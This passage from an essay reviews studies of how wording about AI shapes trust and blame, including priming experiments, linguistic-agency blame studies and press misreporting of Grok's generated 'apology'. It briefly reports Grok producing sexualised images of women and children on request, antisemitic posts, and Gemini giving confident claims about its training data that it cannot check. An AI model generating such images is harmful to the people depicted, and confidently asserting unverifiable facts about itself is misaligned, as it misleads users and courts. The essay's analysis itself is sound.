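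Neither Inie and colleagues nor Silva Luna and colleagues found any sign that people who know less about AI are easier to sway. Reani and colleagues asked about knowledge of finance, which a person can lack while knowing a lot about AI, so the findings don't conflict.

### A chatbot that cares, and one that deceives

One experiment comes closest to settling the two complaints about human-like language, because people were randomly assigned opposite human-like descriptions of the same chatbot. In *Influencing human–AI interaction by priming beliefs about AI can increase perceived trustworthiness*, Pataranutaporn, Liu and colleagues (2023) had a third of their 310 participants read that the chatbot cared about their well-being, a third that it had malicious intentions and would try to deceive them, and a third that it had no motives. Participants then talked to it about mental health for around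 half an hour and judged whether they would recommend it to a friend.

About half the participants talked to a chatbot based on GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020. Pataranutaporn and colleagues report that trust in this chatbot, rated on a seven-point scale, averaged 5.13 in the group that read it was caring, 4.59 in the group that read it had no motives, and 3.81 in the group that read it was malicious. The caring and malicious descriptions were equally human-like but moved trust in opposite directions, so objections to human-like language in general overlook the effect of the particular motive described.

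MIT News' *Is AI in the eye of the beholder?* reports that 88% of people who read that a chatbot was caring came to agree, compared with 44% of those who read that it was malicious. Compared with saying the chatbot had no motives, describing it as caring raised most other ratings, such as whether people would recommend it, by nearly a point, while describing it as malicious made almost no difference. It may therefore be easier to make AI sound friendly than sinister, at least when people can try it for themselves and find it polite.

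The remaining participants talked to a version of ELIZA, a simple rule-based program from the 1960s. It repeated itself and often made no sense. Their trust in it averaged about 2, whichever description they had read. A description therefore seems to have little effect on people who can see that it doesn't fit. Systems in 2026 are far more fluent than GPT-3, which makes either description easier to believe.

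The descriptions also influenced the conversations. People who thought the GPT-3 chatbot was manipulative wrote to it more and more negatively, and its replies became more negative too, which they may have taken as proof that they were right. The comparison with a tool fits a chatbot badly in this respect, because a tool such as a hammer doesn't change when its user distrusts it.

The experiment measured only whether people would rely on one product for one purpose, though, and nobody said whether AI in general seemed dangerous.

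### Which creatures should sound dangerous

None of these studies asked people to judge the danger of an AI after comparing it to a creature, so any implications for creature comparisons are inferred. The best-supported prediction is that a creature will make AI seem more dangerous if it suggests that AI acts without direction, since autonomy raised perceived harm in every Corion experiment that tested it. The experiment on chatbot motives suggests that the creature's intentions also matter, and Kim and McGill's results suggest the same of the audience's sense of control.

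| Comparison | What it suggests | Expected effect on perceived danger |
|---|---|---|
| A loyal sheepdog | Some independence, friendly intentions, an owner in charge | Lower, or no change |
| An ox | Strength, little interest in people, familiar rules | Little change |
| A hurt kitten | Feelings, and very little independence | Little change, but more sympathy |
| A tiger cub | Independence later on, and possibly hostile intentions | Higher |
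| An unknown alien | Its own goals, and intentions that nobody can read | Higher, especially for people who feel powerless |

The differences would probably be small. An outright statement that Corion was autonomous had an effect of between 0.11 and 0.28 on perceived harm, and a passing mention of a tiger gives people much less information. The prediction about aliens is the least certain, because the chatbot experiment tested only "no motives", which is different from "unknown motives".

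Clark's "real and mysterious creature" has most of the features that should alarm people. It acts in ways its makers did not choose, nobody knows what it wants, and the listener is lying in bed in the dark. His warning would probably sound just as serious without the words "coming to life", since sentience had no reliable effect on perceived harm once people knew whether the AI was autonomous.

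## Whether wording moves blame from companies to machines

Even if a description of AI doesn't make people more afraid, it can change whom they blame when something goes wrong. Khlaaf and Olson fear that it does, and Catalini's objection to Patel's essay reflects a similar worry.

The claim is that when a sentence makes an AI the doer, readers blame the AI more and its maker less. The second effect doesn't follow from the first, because people can blame one party more without blaming another less. People who hear that a dog has bitten a child can be angry with the dog without being any less angry with its owner. Wording that makes the AI the doer protects a company only if it also leads readers to blame the company less.

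Blame affects judgments of risk because people generally want to restrain whoever they think caused the harm. Someone who blames the AI will want engineers to retrain it or switch it off, while someone who blames the company will want inspections and fines. Users can also blame the AI to excuse themselves. *Rethinking personhood and agency* warns that people may rationalize a harmful outcome by saying "the system decided". A doctor who explains a wrong diagnosis this way has little reason to check the system's next one.

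### A candle and a tablecloth

The research began with accidents that involved no AI. Fausey and Boroditsky (2010), in *How much for a transitive?*, had 236 Stanford students read about Mrs. Smith, who starts a fire as she leaves a restaurant. In one version "she toppled the candle", and in the other "the candle toppled". Students who read the first version rated her blame at 4.83 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.01 among those who read the second. The first group also wanted her to pay $935 of the $1,500 damage, compared with $689 in the second group.

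The two versions share their nouns, verbs and adjectives but differ slightly in meaning. "The candle toppled" leaves open whether a waiter bumped the table, so some students may have been responding to that possibility rather than to the grammar.

Another of their studies reduces this problem, because many of its 589 participants watched a video of the event, the 2004 Super Bowl show in which Justin Timberlake exposed Janet Jackson's breast. People who read that he "tore part of the bodice" gave him 39% of the blame, while those who read that "part of the bodice tore" gave him 30%. Watching the video did not reliably change this difference.

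Nearly all of Timberlake's extra blame came from the share people had assigned to chance. Jackson's share hardly changed, and the wording had no effect on how much people thought the broadcaster, CBS, should pay. Since CBS was the company in the story, this gives little support to the second part of the claim. But the comparison isn't exact, because "the bodice tore" removes a person from the sentence, while "the AI recommended" puts a machine where a person or company might have been.

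Tonković, Vlašiček and Dumančić repeated the restaurant studies in *Preregistered direct replication of the linguistic frame effect on perceived blame* (2022). They confirmed the results in English, but in Croatian they found a smaller effect on blame and none on the penalty. Posavec extended their work in *The role of linguistic agentivity in the attribution of blame* and found an effect on blame in only some of the accident stories and no effect on penalties in any of them.

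Blame can also influence wording. In records from London's Old Bailey court between 1674 and 1913, 76% of cases with the phrase "broke it" ended in a guilty verdict, compared with 70% of cases with "it broke". Fausey and Boroditsky point out that people may have used more agentive language, such as "broke it", about defendants who were guilty. *Does Linguistic Behavior Influence Blame and Punishment?* supports this explanation, because people who thought someone had caused damage on purpose were more likely to describe it with agentive verbs. A reporter who writes "the AI deleted the files" may therefore have blamed the AI before choosing the verb.

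*Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?* found that people gave an AI more responsibility when the text presented it as an artist rather than an artist's tool. The two versions of the text differed by much more than a verb.

### "Dr. A.I."

Petersen and Almor, of the University of South Carolina, tested both parts of the claim in *Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators*. Students read one of two versions of a text about Dr. A.I., a fictional language model that gives medical advice.

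| Part of the story | The AI as doer | The AI as instrument |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the advice | "based on what it knew about users' symptoms" | "based on the company's data about users' symptoms" |
| The harm | "Dr. A.I. made an error when it recommended a dangerous home cure" | "a recommendation for a dangerous home cure … was generated by Dr A.I." |

In both versions, several people end up in hospital and one dies. The students rated, on a 100-point scale, how responsible the AI, the company and the patients were. The researchers recruited 157 students and analysed the answers of 122, leaving out those who didn't finish or couldn't recall the story.

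The AI's average responsibility rating was almost the same whether it was described as the doer (49.9) or as an instrument (49.1). Petersen and Almor consider these averages uninformative because the answers clustered at 0, 50 and 100. An average of 49 doesn't show the difference between students who blamed the AI completely and those who didn't blame it at all. Petersen and Almor therefore used a statistical model designed for ranked answers, which also accounted for each student's experience with AI.

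In that model, the main effect of wording on the AI's responsibility fell just short of the usual standard for significance (p = 0.06). But only students with little experience of AI held it more responsible when the text described it as the one acting (interaction between wording and experience, z = 2.13, p = 0.032). If experience did not change the effect of wording, an interaction at least this strong would still turn up in about one in thirty experiments.

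This supports the prediction that people with no picture of how AI works adopt whichever one the wording suggests. The paper also cites earlier research in which factory workers saw a robot as more human-like when they read that "Paul waits patiently" than when they read that "UR-5 is switched to idle mode". Technology students didn't show this difference. But the experiments on trust in AI products found no sign that inexperienced people were easier to sway. Also, few of the students in South Carolina had much experience. Half rated theirs at 10 or less out of 100, and the paper's graphs count the 42 students above the average of about 20 as having high experience.

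The two texts also differ in content, although the paper describes them as identical apart from grammar. Only one mentions an "error", and only the other mentions the company's data. A student who blames the company more after reading that it held the data is responding to that information, not to the grammar. Both texts end with the families preparing to sue the company, which may have made every student more inclined to blame it.

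### The company's share

Petersen and Almor also conclude that agentive wording made students at every level of experience hold the company less responsible (z = −2.01, reported as p = 0.036). They report that this effect was stronger among students with more experience (z = 2.42, p = 0.015). If so, knowing more about AI wouldn't stop agentive wording from making people hold companies less responsible.

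The published figures don't fit this conclusion well. On average, students rated the company's responsibility at 72.1 when the AI was the doer and 69.3 when it was an instrument, so the raw difference is slightly in the opposite direction. A z of −2.01 also corresponds to a p of 0.044, not 0.036, though that could be a small reporting error.

The signs of the coefficients are a bigger problem. The effect of wording is negative and its interaction with experience is positive, so as experience rises the effect should shrink and eventually reverse rather than grow stronger.

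The figures for the AI's responsibility, −1.86 and 2.13, have the same signs as those for the company. The researchers take the AI figures to mean that inexperienced students assigned the AI more responsibility when it was the doer. If the company figures mean the same, inexperienced students also held the company more responsible, and only the more experienced ones held it less responsible. That would match the raw averages, because most of the students had little experience. It would also make sense because only the agentive text mentioned an error, and people who read about an error may blame everyone involved.

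This reading is an inference from the published figures, but someone could check it against the researchers' public data. Until someone does, the experiment is weak evidence that wording protects companies.

### Who comes first, second and third

Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, also measured blame in their experiment with 815 Americans. Before and after reading the articles, participants ranked the user, the developer or deployer, and the AI system from most to least responsible in six short cases. In one case, a restaurant's chatbot gives a customer the wrong opening hours.

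The table gives the Bayes factors in favour of no difference between human-like and plain wording. Factors below 3 are inconclusive.

| Whose responsibility | Language models | Recommendation systems | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | 2.64 (inconclusive) | 1.55 (inconclusive) | 6.67 |
| Developer or deployer | 4.91 | 3.63 | 6.36 |
| AI system | 2.82 (inconclusive) | 4.33 | 7.32 |

The developer's row bears most directly on whether wording protects companies, and it favours no difference in every column. After people read about language models, the developer's average rank dropped by 0.03 places in the human-like group and 0.04 in the plain group. The AI's rank dropped by about 0.06 places less in the human-like group, a tiny difference in the direction the claim predicts. A small effect on blame is still possible. When Hou and colleagues assumed that any effects would be half as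 large, the developer's factor for language models fell from 4.91 to 2.60, which is inconclusive too.

Even the packet that warned of catastrophe didn't clearly change whom people blamed. The evidence favoured no change in blame for users and developers, and was inconclusive for the AI.

A ranking can miss a shift in blame, though. Someone who gives the developer 90% of the blame and the AI 10% could move to 60% and 40%, and the developer would still rank first.

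The two experiments also varied different kinds of text. Hou and colleagues reworded general articles about AI, then had all participants judge the same cases, described in the same words. Petersen and Almor reworded the report of the harm itself, which is closer to what a journalist does after an accident. Agentive wording might therefore affect whom readers blame for a particular accident without changing whom they hold responsible for AI in general.

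In a better experiment, researchers would present two versions of the Dr. A.I. story, with exactly the same facts, to many more than 122 people. They would also ask how much the company should pay the families, because having to pay matters more to a company than its score on a survey.

### The apology that xAI didn't make

A news report can also misdirect blame by getting the facts wrong. In January 2026 several news organisations did this in their reporting on Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI built into the social network X. Users had been asking Grok to undress women and children in photographs, and on December 28 it had posted a sexualised image of two young girls.

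When Reuters asked xAI for comment, it received an automatic reply, "Legacy Media Lies". But Grok's account had posted a message expressing regret for "a failure in safeguards" and saying that xAI was reviewing the matter. Ball (2026) explains in *Anthropomorphism Is Breaking Our Ability to Judge AI* that Grok generated this message after a user asked it for a "heartfelt apology". A different request would have produced a different message. Techdirt's *Journalistic Malpractice* (2026) describes a defiant refusal to apologise and another version in the voice of the Star Wars character Jar Jar Binks.

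Parker Molloy collects some of the headlines in *Grok Can't Apologize. Grok Isn't Sentient*. Newsweek wrote that Grok "apologizes", and CNBC reported that Grok said it was "urgently fixing" the problem. Reuters, whose story other outlets seem to have adapted, later changed its headline. Ars Technica's *xAI silent after Grok sexualized images of kids* (2026) explained that xAI hadn't posted the apology, but its first sentence still said that Grok had "admitted" to generating the images.

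Molloy calls this kind of language a gift to technology companies, because the chatbot takes the blame while the executives escape scrutiny. But the reports could help xAI even if no reader blamed Grok, because readers who think a repair is under way have less reason to demand one. Even someone who held xAI entirely responsible would have come away believing that the company had admitted a fault and was repairing it. xAI had told Reuters no such thing, and Grok had no way to investigate what had gone wrong.

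Changing the verbs alone would not have prevented the mistake. Ball also quotes a line from The Guardian, "xAI says it is working to improve systems after lapses in safeguards". The line doesn't describe AI in human terms, yet it is the most misleading of the examples because it attributes the chatbot's text to the company. The reporters needed to find out who had written the message.

Their mistake was partly understandable, because xAI has published both its own statements and its chatbot's output under Grok's name, which makes them easy to confuse. In July 2025, it used Grok's official account to publish a real apology for the chatbot's antisemitic posts, according to Gold in *xAI issues lengthy apology for violent and antisemitic Grok social media posts*.

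Molloy's claim that executives "face no scrutiny whatsoever" also turned out to be too strong. According to Associated Press reports carried by PBS, Malaysia and Indonesia had blocked Grok by January 12, and X soon announced limits on editing pictures of real people. The false reports may have delayed this pressure but didn't prevent it.

Treating a chatbot as a witness can also hurt the company that made it. Ball describes a legal complaint against Google in which lawyers for the publishers Hachette and Cengage say that Google's Gemini "confirmed" that its training data included a particular novel. Gemini's answer is weaker evidence than an author's admission in a plagiarism case that they had read a book, because Gemini can't look through its training data and could have given the same confident answer if the novel had never been there. The passages it quoted from the novel are better evidence,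 because the lawyers can check them against the book.
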